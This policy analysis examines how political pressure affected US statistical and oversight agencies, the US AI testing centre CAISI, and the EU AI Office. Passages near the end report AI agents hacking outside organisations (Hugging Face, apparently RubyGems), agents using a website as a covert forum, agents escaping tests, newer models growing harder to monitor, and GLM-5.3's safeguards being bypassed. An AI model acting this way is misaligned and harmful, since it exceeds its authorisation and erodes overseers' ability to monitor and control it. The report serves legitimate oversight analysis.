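Bloom, Groshen and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Reliable Statistics*, tried to measure the cost of this distrust. A newspaper-based index of economic policy uncertainty averaged 251 in the week before the dismissal and 378 in the week after. They subtracted the rise they would expect from revisions as large as those of 1 August, which left 118 points. A Federal Reserve governor had also resigned that day, and trade policy was in the news, so they attributed only 18.6% of the remaining rise to the dismissal. That was the share of articles mentioning uncertainty that also mentioned McEntarfer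 or the bureau. The result was 22 points, which they estimate meant roughly $20 billion in lost output.

Counting articles is a crude way to estimate how much each cause contributed. Another method in the same paper gives 83 points, nearly four times as much. Erica Groshen, a co-author, is a former commissioner of the bureau. The direction of the effect is plausible, but the dollar figure is very uncertain.

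Career staff defended the numbers in a public statement a month after the dismissal, but NPR (2025) withheld their names because they feared reprisal. The Senate also seems to have provided some protection. Trump first nominated E.J. Antoni, a critic of the bureau, but withdrew the nomination after some Republicans objected. In August 2026 the Senate confirmed Brett Matsumoto, an economist who had joined the bureau in 2015. He promised that career staff would approve any change of method.

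The dismissal did not clearly cause any of the five steps from report to check (receipt, record, assessment, disclosure and action) to fail at the bureau. The bureau has no household data for October 2025, but that was because of a 43-day government shutdown. Assessment is at some risk because more than a third of senior posts were vacant at the start of 2026. Mutikani traces the bureau's problems to years of low funding under both parties and to the mass layoffs and resignations of 2025, so the vacancies are not good evidence of the dismissal's effects either.

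This case counts against the simplest version of the theory, in which one dismissal is enough to silence an agency. But the bureau announces its release dates in advance, and thousands of people would notice a missing jobs report, whereas an agency could withhold a report about an AI incident without anyone outside noticing.

### The inspectors general

An inspector general audits and investigates a federal agency from within. The president can remove inspectors general at the largest agencies, but since 2022 has been legally required to give Congress 30 days' notice and "detailed and case-specific reasons", according to Law & Crime. Congress added the requirement for reasons after Trump dismissed several inspectors general in his first term, citing little more than a loss of confidence.

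On 24 January 2025 the White House dismissed 17 inspectors general, by CBS News' count. It cited "changing priorities" in a two-sentence email, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*. Eight of them sued. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes wrote that Trump had obviously broken the law, but she refused to reinstate them because the president could lawfully remove them again after giving 30 days' notice. She paused the case until the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter*. In July 2026 the two sides were still preparing to ask for a final judgment.

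A rule that requires only notice and reasons therefore gave these officials very little protection. Congress could write the same rule for an official who receives AI reports, but it would need to add a penalty, such as keeping the official in office until the notice period ends.

A wish for friendlier watchdogs explains the dismissals better than an ordinary change of government does. New presidents normally replace political appointees, but inspectors general do not set policy, and Reyes noted that the eight had served under multiple administrations. The dismissals also came four days into the new term, too early to be punishment for findings about it. Government Executive (2026) reported that by April 2026 the Senate had confirmed eight of Trump's nominees, most of whom had worked in one of his administrations.

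The Partnership for Public Service's *Oversight diminished* (2026) found that inspectors general at Cabinet departments issued, on average, 15% fewer audit reports and 25% fewer investigative reports in the first half of fiscal year 2026, compared with the average for 2020 to 2024. By May 2026 the average inspector general's office had 19% fewer staff than in December 2024.

These averages cannot isolate the effect of the dismissals. The 43-day shutdown took up nearly a quarter of the half-year from October 2025 to March 2026 and could account for much of the decline. Staff cuts probably contributed too. The offices at the Treasury, Education and Housing departments lost the most staff, between 25% and 31%, and had the largest drops in investigative reports, 54% to 59%. But the administration was cutting staff across the government and might have cut these offices even if their heads had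 stayed. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general was not dismissed, but one of that office's reports took nine months to reach the public.

Changes to individual reports are more revealing. In *From Watchdogs to ‘Lapdogs’*, NOTUS describes drafts it obtained from the office that oversees the Department of Veterans Affairs. The office's new head, Cheryl Mason, had been a senior adviser to the department's secretary. The published report omitted the drafts' sections on how the loss of primary care doctors was affecting the health system. Mason told staff that the subject was outside the report's scope.

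Mason also ended the office's early public alerts about urgent problems after the secretary's office complained that they distracted senior staff. Congressional committees used to get a week's notice of reports and an offer of a briefing on any that were not routine. They now get a briefing only on request, when the report comes out. Mason confirmed both changes, called the alerts burdensome, and said the office remained independent and that she alone made its final decisions. Much of the rest of the article relies on unnamed employees, who may resent a new boss, but the drafts and Mason's account do not depend on them.

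Counting reports would not have revealed most of this, because a report still counts when its most awkward section has been removed. To detect such removals in AI reports, a legislature would need a right to see the draft or the underlying test results.

There are also signs of self-censorship. Larry Turner, the dismissed inspector general of the Labor Department, told NOTUS that a successor's open support for the administration makes staff "reluctant to write certain things". An employee of the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, said the agency had not started a couple of projects because they "were not going to go anywhere", and that staff had spent extra time on the tone of reports because they were nervous about the administration. The employee's account weakens the case for simply moving the recipient of frontier AI reports into the legislative branch. The recipient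 would be safer from dismissal there but would still depend on the executive for information.

Even so, some officials kept publishing unwelcome findings. The Education Department's inspector general's office devoted a section of one report to the department's refusal to cooperate, and said in another that the department would not hand over an organisation chart. The Homeland Security inspector general's office recorded more than 20 delayed or denied requests in six months. Its head wrote to Congress in March 2026, and Public Citizen's *Undoing Accountability* lists the databases that the office had lost access to or been refused access to, several of them on immigration enforcement.

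The White House budget office also moved to cut off funding for the inspectors general's central council, which runs the website where they publish their reports, according to the Daily Herald's *Trump administration moves to defund inspector general watchdog group*. Government Executive reported that the budget office backed down under pressure from Senate Republicans.

Three of the five steps failed at least partly. Departments withheld information (receipt), offices lost the people who evaluate it (assessment), and Mason, the head of the Veterans Affairs office, removed findings before publication (disclosure). The disclosure failure is the most clearly connected to the dismissals, because Mason got the job as a result of one.

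### The Cyber Safety Review Board

The Cyber Safety Review Board was probably the closest thing the United States had to an investigator of AI incidents. The Department of Homeland Security established it in 2022 to find out how major cyberattacks happened. Its members came from government and private companies. It investigated Log4Shell (a flaw in widely used software), the hacking group Lapsus$, and the 2023 theft of emails from Microsoft's systems.

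In January 2025 the Cyber Safety Review Board was investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state-backed group that had broken into major American telecoms companies. The Department of Homeland Security then ended the membership of all its advisory committees, including the board. The department said in a memo that it wanted to stop the misuse of resources and focus on national security (Security Magazine, *Trump administration dismisses Cyber Safety Review Board (CSRB)*, 2025). It told members they were welcome to reapply (Gizmodo, *Trump's DHS Guts Board Investigating Chinese Hacking Group Salt Typhoon*).

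The board published nothing on Salt Typhoon. Senators asked the department in May 2025 to re-establish the board (Senator Warner's office, 2025), but the department had not done so by July 2026.

None of this proves that anyone wanted to hide the board's findings. The department cleared every committee, and the hackers had got in under the previous administration, so a report would mostly have embarrassed that administration and the phone companies. New governments do choose new advisers, but *DHS Axes All Advisory Committee Members* (2025), a post by someone who had served on or worked with two of the department's committees, says clearing them all contradicted past practice. An ordinary change of advisers would also have let the board finish its investigation or put new members in charge of it.

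The failure came at the assessment stage. The board lost its members before it could reach a conclusion, so it had nothing to disclose. Other agencies could still investigate the hack, so the government did not lose all knowledge of it, but the public lost an account from people whose job was to explain the causes. No statute required the board to exist, so a memo was enough to end its work. Britain's AI Security Institute is vulnerable in the same way because no statute requires it to exist either.

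Trump also dismissed the Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which checks whether counter-terrorism programmes respect people's rights. This left the board without a quorum. Brookings' *Why dismantling the PCLOB and CSRB threatens privacy and national security* notes that the board could no longer issue its own reports, but that its staff or one remaining member could still publish one on a surveillance programme because the board had opened that project while it had a quorum. An AI commission could apply this more broadly by letting any single member publish findings when the others are gone.

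### The Federal Trade Commission without Democrats

The FTC continued to ask AI companies for information after Trump dismissed its two Democratic commissioners in March 2025. In September 2025 its three remaining members, all Republicans, voted unanimously to order seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, to explain how they test and monitor companion chatbots for risks to children.

The FTC became more lenient in one AI case, against Rytr, whose writing assistant could generate customer reviews. In September 2024 the FTC, then under a Democratic majority, accused Rytr of helping its customers deceive people. The case was one of five in a campaign called Operation AI Comply, according to Reed Smith's *Rewriting Rytr*. Rytr settled, and the final order in December 2024 banned it from offering any service for generating reviews.

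In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told the FTC to review its past orders and seek to change or cancel any that "unduly burden AI innovation". According to Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*, the commission first acted on this instruction that December, when it cancelled the Rytr order.

The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* cites the plan but mostly argues that Rytr had broken no law. The 2024 complaint mentioned that some users had generated hundreds or thousands of reviews, but it did not allege that anyone had published them or that Rytr knew of any illegal use. The tool had honest uses, such as drafting a review for the customer to edit. The commission promised to keep pursuing companies that use AI to deceive people.

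An ordinary change of policy explains much of this. Andrew Ferguson, who became the FTC's chairman in 2025, and Melissa Holyoak, another Republican, had both published dissents against the case in September 2024, before the election and the plan. Ferguson argued that the same reasoning would condemn anyone who made pencils or printers. He already opposed the case, so he needed no threat of dismissal to reach this result.

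The Democrats' absence may still have affected the outcome. Holyoak had left by December 2025, and Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Vacates Consent Order Against AI Company Rytr* (2025) reported that only two of the five seats were filled, both by Republicans. They voted 2–0 to vacate the order. If the two Democrats had still been in office and voted to keep it, a 2–2 tie would have left it in place, though Trump could have prevented a tie by appointing a third Republican.

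With them gone, no commissioner was left in 2025 to give the public a written argument for keeping the order. In 2024 the minority members' dissents had set out the weaknesses of the case, and the commission relied on them a year later. Rytr had agreed to the cancellation and waived its procedural rights, so neither side in the proceeding had a reason to defend the order.

This case affected the action step, because the commission withdrew a penalty after the White House asked for a review. Whether that was a failure depends on whether the original case was sound. The White House gave its instruction in public and the commission published its reasons, which is close to the open presidential direction that Kagan defends. If the commission had instead decided not to open a case, there would have been no published reasons, and with no minority members in office, nobody on the commission would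 have had a political motive to reveal the decision.

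## The US AI testing centre, 2023 to 2026

CAISI handles evidence about frontier AI, unlike the agencies whose officials the Trump administration dismissed in 2025. Developers give it access to their models, often before release, and its staff test what the models can do. No law protects its director or its findings from political leaders, so its record is the best available evidence of what happens to AI findings when those leaders control the agency that receives them.

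### An office without a statute

The Commerce Department created the centre as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, at President Joe Biden's direction (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurements and technical standards and does not regulate companies. This suited a new testing body because developers could show its engineers a model without giving evidence to a regulator.

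No law makes the centre independent, although ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) calls it an "independent division" of the Commerce Department. Congress has passed none of the bills that would write the centre into law. Its director works under the NIST director and the Commerce Secretary, both of whom the president can dismiss at will. The secretary could also close the centre without Congress's approval.

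The centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives and a tenth of what the sponsors of the Great American AI Act proposed. With a budget that small, it matters if a few engineers leave or a developer stops cooperating.

Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first testing agreements on 29 August 2024, according to the EA Crux Project, an unofficial wiki. The agreements would give the institute access to the companies' major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that they did not provide for public transparency about the tests and did not include every frontier developer. The institute and its British counterpart nevertheless published joint tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and OpenAI's o1 the next month.

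### The new name and mission

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established the institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. In a statement that Mitchell quotes, Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". By October 2026 the centre had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, a name that includes Trump's preferred term for AI.

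The new mission kept the testing work but added the promotion of American AI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists unclassified evaluations of "demonstrable risks" such as hacking and biological and chemical weapons. It also lists assessments of rival countries' systems, and international work to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". A March slide from NIST (2026) listed five focus areas for the centre: AI adoption in the US economy, support for American AI abroad, competition with China, secure deployment of American AI, and its protection from adversaries.

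An evaluator with these aims has little reason to publicise a serious flaw in an American model, even if nobody threatens its director. Reporting that a Chinese model is insecure, however, serves nearly all of these aims. The change of mission may therefore have affected the centre's publications well before the events of 2026.

Testing continued under the new name, and more companies agreed to take part. In May 2026 the Commerce Department announced renegotiated agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Defense One's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026). NIST said that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by then and could test models with reduced safeguards (The AI Tea's *NIST expands CAISI agreements for pre-deployment frontier AI testing*). Such tests let the centre measure what a model could do for someone who had stolen it and removed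 its protections. The centre published only a few of its evaluations, so most of its findings were already private before any reports of an order to stop publishing.

The centre had also agreed to help the General Services Administration evaluate AI systems when the government buys them. This work brings the centre closer to checking the government itself, because a bad result could embarrass the agencies that want the product.

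### Three heads in four months

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to direct the centre, but dropped him within days. The department told Mitchell that it had decided to "move in a different direction" and had picked somebody else while Burns was still completing the hiring process. A correction to Mitchell's story removed a statement that Burns would leave the centre, which is consistent with the department's account that he had not properly started.

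The Washington Post reported instead that Burns was already director and that officials asked him to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic, according to a summary by MeriTalk, a government technology news site. Anthropic was in a dispute with the administration at the time because it had refused the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models. The Pentagon had declared the company a supply-chain risk.

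Both accounts could be partly true, since Burns could have accepted the job before finishing the paperwork. The department could reasonably have hesitated because he would have judged the models of two former employers, but it did not give that reason. Nothing in either account suggests that Burns lost the post over a finding, and he had no time to make one. If the Post is right, the White House rejected him over his past employer. Any later candidate would have noticed that, as would any engineer at the centre who had worked for a company out of favour.

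His replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. Fall resigned in July, about three months after he took over. Axios' *Scoop* reported no reason. A Commerce official said the appointment had always been temporary, which is plausible, but the department had announced him as "the next Director" without calling the job temporary.

NIST's director, Arvind Raman, then became acting director of the centre, less than a month after he took office at NIST. The department expected to name a permanent head within weeks, but ABC News reported on 8 November that the department had still not named one and that other staff had also left. An acting head who also runs the parent agency has less time for the centre and risks losing two jobs instead of one.

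### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed an order on 2 June 2026 that gave the lead in testing to other parts of the government. Its text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up the following process:

1. Officials develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects sensitive government networks, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
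3. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is still developing meets that threshold.
4. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to "other trusted partners", and may work with officials to choose those partners.

The Treasury, the Pentagon (acting through the NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security (acting through CISA, its cybersecurity agency) are in charge. CAISI does not appear in the order. The order requires the three departments to consult the Commerce Department, through NIST's director, but Commerce is not on the list of those the NSA's director must consult about the threshold.

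All of this is voluntary. The order rules out any mandatory licence or government approval for new models. It also gives nobody a right to sue to enforce it. The departments may share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but the order does not require them to tell Congress or the public anything.

There are good reasons to involve the NSA. It knows more about hacking than NIST does, and a classified process can draw on secret knowledge of foreign hackers' techniques and keep tests that reveal new methods of attack off public websites. But the NSA may want to use the models it judges. According to the Congressional Research Service, three days after the order Trump issued a memorandum telling the national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals". The NSA was reportedly already using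 Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a powerful hacking model, despite the Pentagon's dispute with the company.

Classification also makes speaking out riskier. Suppose the official in the theory section, who valued disclosure at 1, could also go to prison for releasing a classified result, and counts prison as a loss of 50. A 2% chance of prison would then cancel the full value of disclosure, even if nobody can dismiss the official. NSA staff have a lawful route to the congressional intelligence committees through an inspector general, but the official would have to trust it.

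It is also unclear how freely a developer can decline to take part. The Congressional Research Service mentions that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities. Other developers may conclude that cooperating is safer than refusing, but they may also hesitate to tell the government about some of their models' abilities.

CBS News reported that the White House finalised the details of the voluntary framework in August but had not published them by 10 September. Outsiders therefore could not see which results CAISI would produce, who would read them, or what a developer had promised. Security can justify keeping a test result secret, but it is a much weaker reason for keeping the programme's rules secret, because the White House could have published them without the threshold and the test methods.

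### The reported order to stop publishing

On 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the government put the order into effect. The order's text does not require such a pause. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* notes that the newspaper relied on unnamed sources, and describes a fight inside the White House over who should review powerful models and how much the public should see.

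Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected in a letter on 26 June (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He supported the NSA's role but asked that the administration, "to the extent possible, allow its research to be published". He argued that published findings help other researchers build better tests, and that the centre's reports on Chinese models help American businesses avoid unsafe ones.

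Senator Budd addressed the letter to two White House officials, national cyber director Sean Cairncross and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios. He sent Lutnick only a copy, apparently because he thought the centre's own department was not the place to ask for it to publish again.

The letter does not independently confirm the pause, because Budd cited the Journal as the source. ABC News reported in November that members of Congress had begun asking in August why the reports had stopped. OpenAI had also asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support, so at least one of the companies it tested did not see it as a threat.

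The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argued more broadly that cuts to agencies, contradictory policies and openness to outside interests undermine trust in the administration's ability to oversee AI. Such distrust can reduce the value of even accurate findings, as it did at the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

### Output before and after June 2026

NIST's list of the centre's publications continues to late November, so ABC News's statement that the centre "has stopped publishing its research" is too broad.

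| Kind of publication | Examples before June 2026 | June to November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports on a US developer's model | Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 (late 2024) | None listed |
| Reports on Chinese models | DeepSeek models (September 2025), DeepSeek V4 Pro (May 2026) | GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 (July), GLM-5.3 (September) |
| Guidance and methods | Evaluation statistics, monitoring of models in use | Incident response (October), draft on measuring "uplift" (November) |

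CAISI finished its assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on 8 July, less than a month after the reported pause. It judged the model similar to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in overall ability and to Anthropic's Opus 4.6 in hacking. The report included American models only for comparison with the Chinese one, and those models were already on sale.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared within days of the model's release on 16 July. The centre published its report on GLM-5.3 on 17 September. If officials did order a complete stop in June, it either ended within weeks or never covered Chinese models.

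The gap opened long before June 2026, so the first row of the table does not prove censorship. After 2024, NIST's list includes a post about working with American developers and several about methods, but no full report on an American model. The pause may have prevented reports that the May agreements would have led to, but it cannot explain why no such reports appeared in the 17 months before it.

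Part of the pattern has an innocent explanation. When a developer releases a model's weights, anyone can download and test this "open-weight" model, so the centre needs no permission to publish a report on it. To test unreleased American models, the centre relies on companies to grant access voluntarily, and they may insist on confidentiality. A developer that saw its model's failures in a public report could refuse the next test. But the companies had let the institute publish in 2024, so confidentiality did not always prevent publication.

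National security is a weaker explanation for the choice of models. GLM-5.3 has strong hacking abilities, and in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, an Anthropic study, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to bypass its safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts. Reporting publicly that a freely available model is good at hacking could help criminals choose their tools, yet the centre published such a report, presumably because defenders needed the warning more. The same reasoning would support publishing at least a short summary for many American models after release. It is less persuasive for an unreleased model, because a report might alert foreign spies that the model is worth stealing.

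Anthropic's study also illustrates which of the centre's findings outsiders can replace with their own. A company, a university or a foreign government can check the centre's work on GLM-5.3. In the month before an American model's release, staff at CAISI and the other agencies with access may be the only people outside the company who know what the model can do. Since June 2026, the centre's public reports have covered the models for which the public needs the centre least, because outsiders can test them too.

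In July 2026, NIST opened a separate testing platform, the AI Technology Evaluation. Outside experts supply data that has never been public, developers submit models, and NIST scores the results on a common scale. Using unpublished data makes it harder for developers to prepare their models for the test, and such preparation is a real problem in AI evaluation. Defense One reported that the first tasks involved analysing images in quantum science, genomics and public safety. These measurements are useful, but they would not show whether a model could hack into a power company, so the platform does not replace the missing reports.

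The guidance is more relevant to incidents. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) recommends ten voluntary practices for companies whose AI agents act without authorisation. The last two are to notify the government and to share information publicly. Its definition of an incident covers significant uninstructed actions that compromise an operator's controls, even if they affect no one outside the company. Unlike California's threshold, this definition would probably cover OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face.

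The same definition excludes behaviour that someone deliberately planted in a model. A footnote treats the actions of an "intentionally backdoored model" as instructed, so they don't count as the primary cause of this kind of incident. The exclusion makes technical sense because sabotage and loss of control need different responses. But it would also exclude a model that a company had secretly made loyal to one politician, as the FRONTIER Act's definition probably would.

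In November the centre asked for comments by 22 February 2027 on NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), draft guidance on measuring how much AI increases what people can do. The centre's technical work has clearly continued, and it may improve tests run by others. The public can learn from the draft how to evaluate a dangerous model, but not which models are dangerous.

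### Officials who answer to the White House

The administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed a story in The Information on 12 October. Lutnick had reportedly invited the two men in about April, before the executive order, to co-manage the centre. The invitation would explain why Budd wrote to them.

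ABC News gave a slightly different version on 8 November. Two former officials said the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report to one of its offices "informally". The former officials spoke anonymously to avoid repercussions for people still working there.

A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring the centre's leaders closer to White House AI policymaking. This concern is reasonable because, under the executive order, several departments share the work and may have a model for only 30 days, and results that arrive after its release are of little use. The White House can settle disputes between departments faster than NIST can.

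Supporters add that working near the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The centre is obscure and has $10 million, so it needs both. But there was no sign of more money by early November, and prominence inside the White House does little to help legislators see test results. Officials could have solved the coordination problem by sending every result to Kratsios and Cairncross while NIST kept the right to publish. Moving the people who write the results gives the White House a chance to influence the results before others see them. Critics told ABC News that findings could be altered or muted to please the technology industry, though nobody has reported a case of this.

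An informal reporting line also lacks the openness that Kagan's case for presidential control depends on. If the centre delays a report, the Commerce Department can say that it did not order the delay, and the White House can say that the centre belongs to the Commerce Department.

The arrangement was also unstable. Hindustan Times' *Kirsten Davies set to replace Sean Cairncross as national cyber director* (2026) reported that Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, was set to replace Cairncross in November. One of the two people supervising the centre's officials would then come from a department that buys and uses frontier AI.

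Trump created a Super Intelligence Force above them. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, reports that Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the group, which includes Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Its job is to carry out a voluntary safety accord with six frontier developers. Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, reports that Clayton may let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards.

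Trump described the accord as "tremendous self-policing", and by November the administration had not explained how it would monitor compliance. If a self-regulatory body collects developers' reports, companies will have more influence over the recipient. If the Force collects them, they will go to a group made up of the vice president and presidential appointees, led by an intelligence chief whose agencies work mostly in secret. The White House has also commissioned a report on AI risks from the president's council of science advisers, whose members he also chooses.

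### Which steps failed

Political interference shows most clearly in disclosure, but the evidence for it is one newspaper report based on unnamed sources. A senator from the president's own party took the report seriously, although the centre's publication record partly contradicts it. The administration most likely restricted reports on American models and let the centre continue publishing those on Chinese ones. Nobody outside the government can tell how many finished evaluations it is holding back, or whether any would embarrass a company or the president.

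Unlike the Bureau of Labor Statistics, CAISI had no release calendar and no duty to publish, so officials could stop its reports without breaking any commitment.

Turnover at the top disrupted the centre's assessments less than might be expected. It produced three reports on Chinese models in about ten weeks while it was losing one director and waiting for the next, so its engineers could evidently still work quickly. The NSA's takeover of the most sensitive judgments about hacking was a bigger change, since outsiders are even less likely to see the NSA's assessments.

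Developers signed new agreements in May and no company is known to have withdrawn, so access continued. The order changed who receives that access by giving security agencies the leading role. There is no evidence that files were lost, although informal reporting increases the risk that important instructions are never written down. The centre never had the power to investigate or penalise anyone. It could only give others a reason to act, so publication was its main source of influence.

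### Whether for-cause protection would have helped

A rule that the director could be dismissed only for cause would probably have prevented little of this. It might have protected Burns if he had already taken office and if working for Anthropic did not count as a valid cause. But such rules normally protect only people who already hold the post, and according to the Commerce Department, Burns had not finished the hiring process. Fall resigned, so the rule would have helped him only if someone had forced him out. The rule also would not fill an empty post, and an administration that dislikes protected directors could rely on acting ones.

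The order to stop publishing would also have remained in force, because a director with a secure job may still have to follow a lawful instruction, and refusing one could itself be cause for dismissal. To keep publishing, the director would have needed a legal right to publish or a statutory duty to do so by a fixed date. Job protection also would not have stopped Trump from giving the lead to the NSA, or the White House from taking over three of the director's senior staff.

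Congress would have to pass a law protecting CAISI's director from removal, and the courts might strike it down. The director might qualify for the *Morrison* exception because the director serves under other officials and cannot make rules for companies or fine them, but no court has applied the exception to a testing centre.

A protected director could still have been useful in June 2026, when Budd asked about the reported pause. The director could have told the Senate whether the instruction existed, who gave it and which reports it covered, with much less fear of losing the job. If the answer was not classified, senators could then have debated a confirmed order instead of a newspaper story.

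## How the EU AI Office and Britain's institute have acted under political pressure

The EU's AI Office and Britain's AI Security Institute both work inside departments run by politicians, and neither has to publish what it learns about frontier models. The British institute has still published test results for named models. The AI Office has far greater legal powers but has so far published very little about individual models.

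### Staff and vacancies at the AI Office

In September 2025 the AI Office had more than 125 staff and planned to hire 35 more by the end of the year, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. It had no head for its safety unit and no lead scientific adviser, although applications for the adviser's post had closed in December 2024. About 19 months after that deadline, the European Commission announced in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) that it had chosen the Oxford computer scientist Alessandro Abate as adviser.

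The delays have ordinary causes. Transformer found that the office advertised salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, far below what AI companies pay, and that hiring takes several months. Staff must be EU citizens, and there is informal pressure to balance nationalities. Slow hiring weakens the office much as a budget cut would, though none of this suggests that anyone set out to weaken it.

When the office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, its safety unit, which evaluates the most advanced models, had 36 people, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*. In May, five members of the European Parliament from different political groups had warned that the office's resources did not match its tasks. ABC News' *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported that 38 more people were joining the office. But in late September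 the safety unit still had only about 40, according to a New York Times article summarised in Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (2026). Most of the new staff had therefore either joined other parts of the office or already been counted among the 36.

The Commission also chose the members of the scientific panel that can alert it to dangerous models, including the chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who has long studied catastrophic risks from AI. It would probably have chosen differently if it had wanted a docile panel. The panel first met in person on 23 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. It has not publicly issued an alert, but alerts can stay confidential, so this is weak evidence that it has found nothing.

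### The first requests for information

Until August 2026 the AI Office supervised developers through "technical compliance dialogues". The European Commission still calls these its first choice and says it may use formal powers when they are not enough. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers, describes the earlier approach as very cooperative. Private dialogue may well fix problems faster than a legal case, but outsiders can't see whether a developer changed a dangerous practice or only promised to.

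The EU AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, three weeks after its powers took effect. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, described them in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The office asked some developers of the most advanced models how they prevent people or AI from stealing the models, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. It also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. The Commission must send a second request before it can fine a company for failing to reply.

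Virkkunen did not name the companies. In October, Euronews reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests after their agents hacked outside organisations. According to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged them insufficient. If that is right, the office followed its stated policy of escalating when dialogue fails. In November it asked both companies further questions about how many incidents had occurred, where they affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

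The Commission has criticised developers in public. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said on 11 September that it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order", and that the Commission could recall a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). By early December, however, it had announced no formal proceedings against a model developer, no evaluation results and no fine.

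Four months is too short to call this timidity. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, the Commission took about four months to open its first formal case, against the social network X. Christoph notes that none of the early cases led to a fine in the first year. Lawyers also dispute whether the AI Act covers an agent that escapes from a test, because the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, argues that OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

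### Incidents that OpenAI did and did not report

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face hack to the AI Office but, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, did not report two other incidents. In one, its agents used a German-language website as an improvised discussion forum. In the other, independent researchers found that the agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software library, in May 2026 and had apparently tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI said the agents had used the library for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the researchers' claim about the flaw.

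A Commission spokesperson confirmed that the AI Office knew about the RubyGems incident and had received no formal report. The disclosure was useful because outsiders can seldom find out whether a company has filed a report, and it revealed no trade secrets or attack methods. But journalists knew to ask only because researchers had already published the story.

Euractiv points out that these cases also suggest OpenAI interprets "serious incident" narrowly. The law does not clearly say how severe an event must be to qualify. Even an AI Office free of political pressure would still have learned about RubyGems from third parties.

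Members of the European Parliament have less access to the information than the AI Office does. After the Hugging Face hack, Brando Benifei, Parliament's lead on AI, complained in July that "we learned of it from a corporate blog". In November the AI Office gave the AI Act's Advisory Forum, which includes companies and campaign groups, an overview of AI capabilities and incidents. The AI Board, where member states sit, also heard an overview of technological developments. These presentations reach people whom the Commission does not employ, but the Commission decides what goes into them and can leave out an awkward case.

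### The digital omnibus

The clearest political change to the AI Act was a delay in applying some of its rules. The Commission publicly ruled out any pause in the law in July 2025, but proposed one that November in a package of amendments called the digital omnibus. The final version postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems from August 2026 to December 2027, and to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products.

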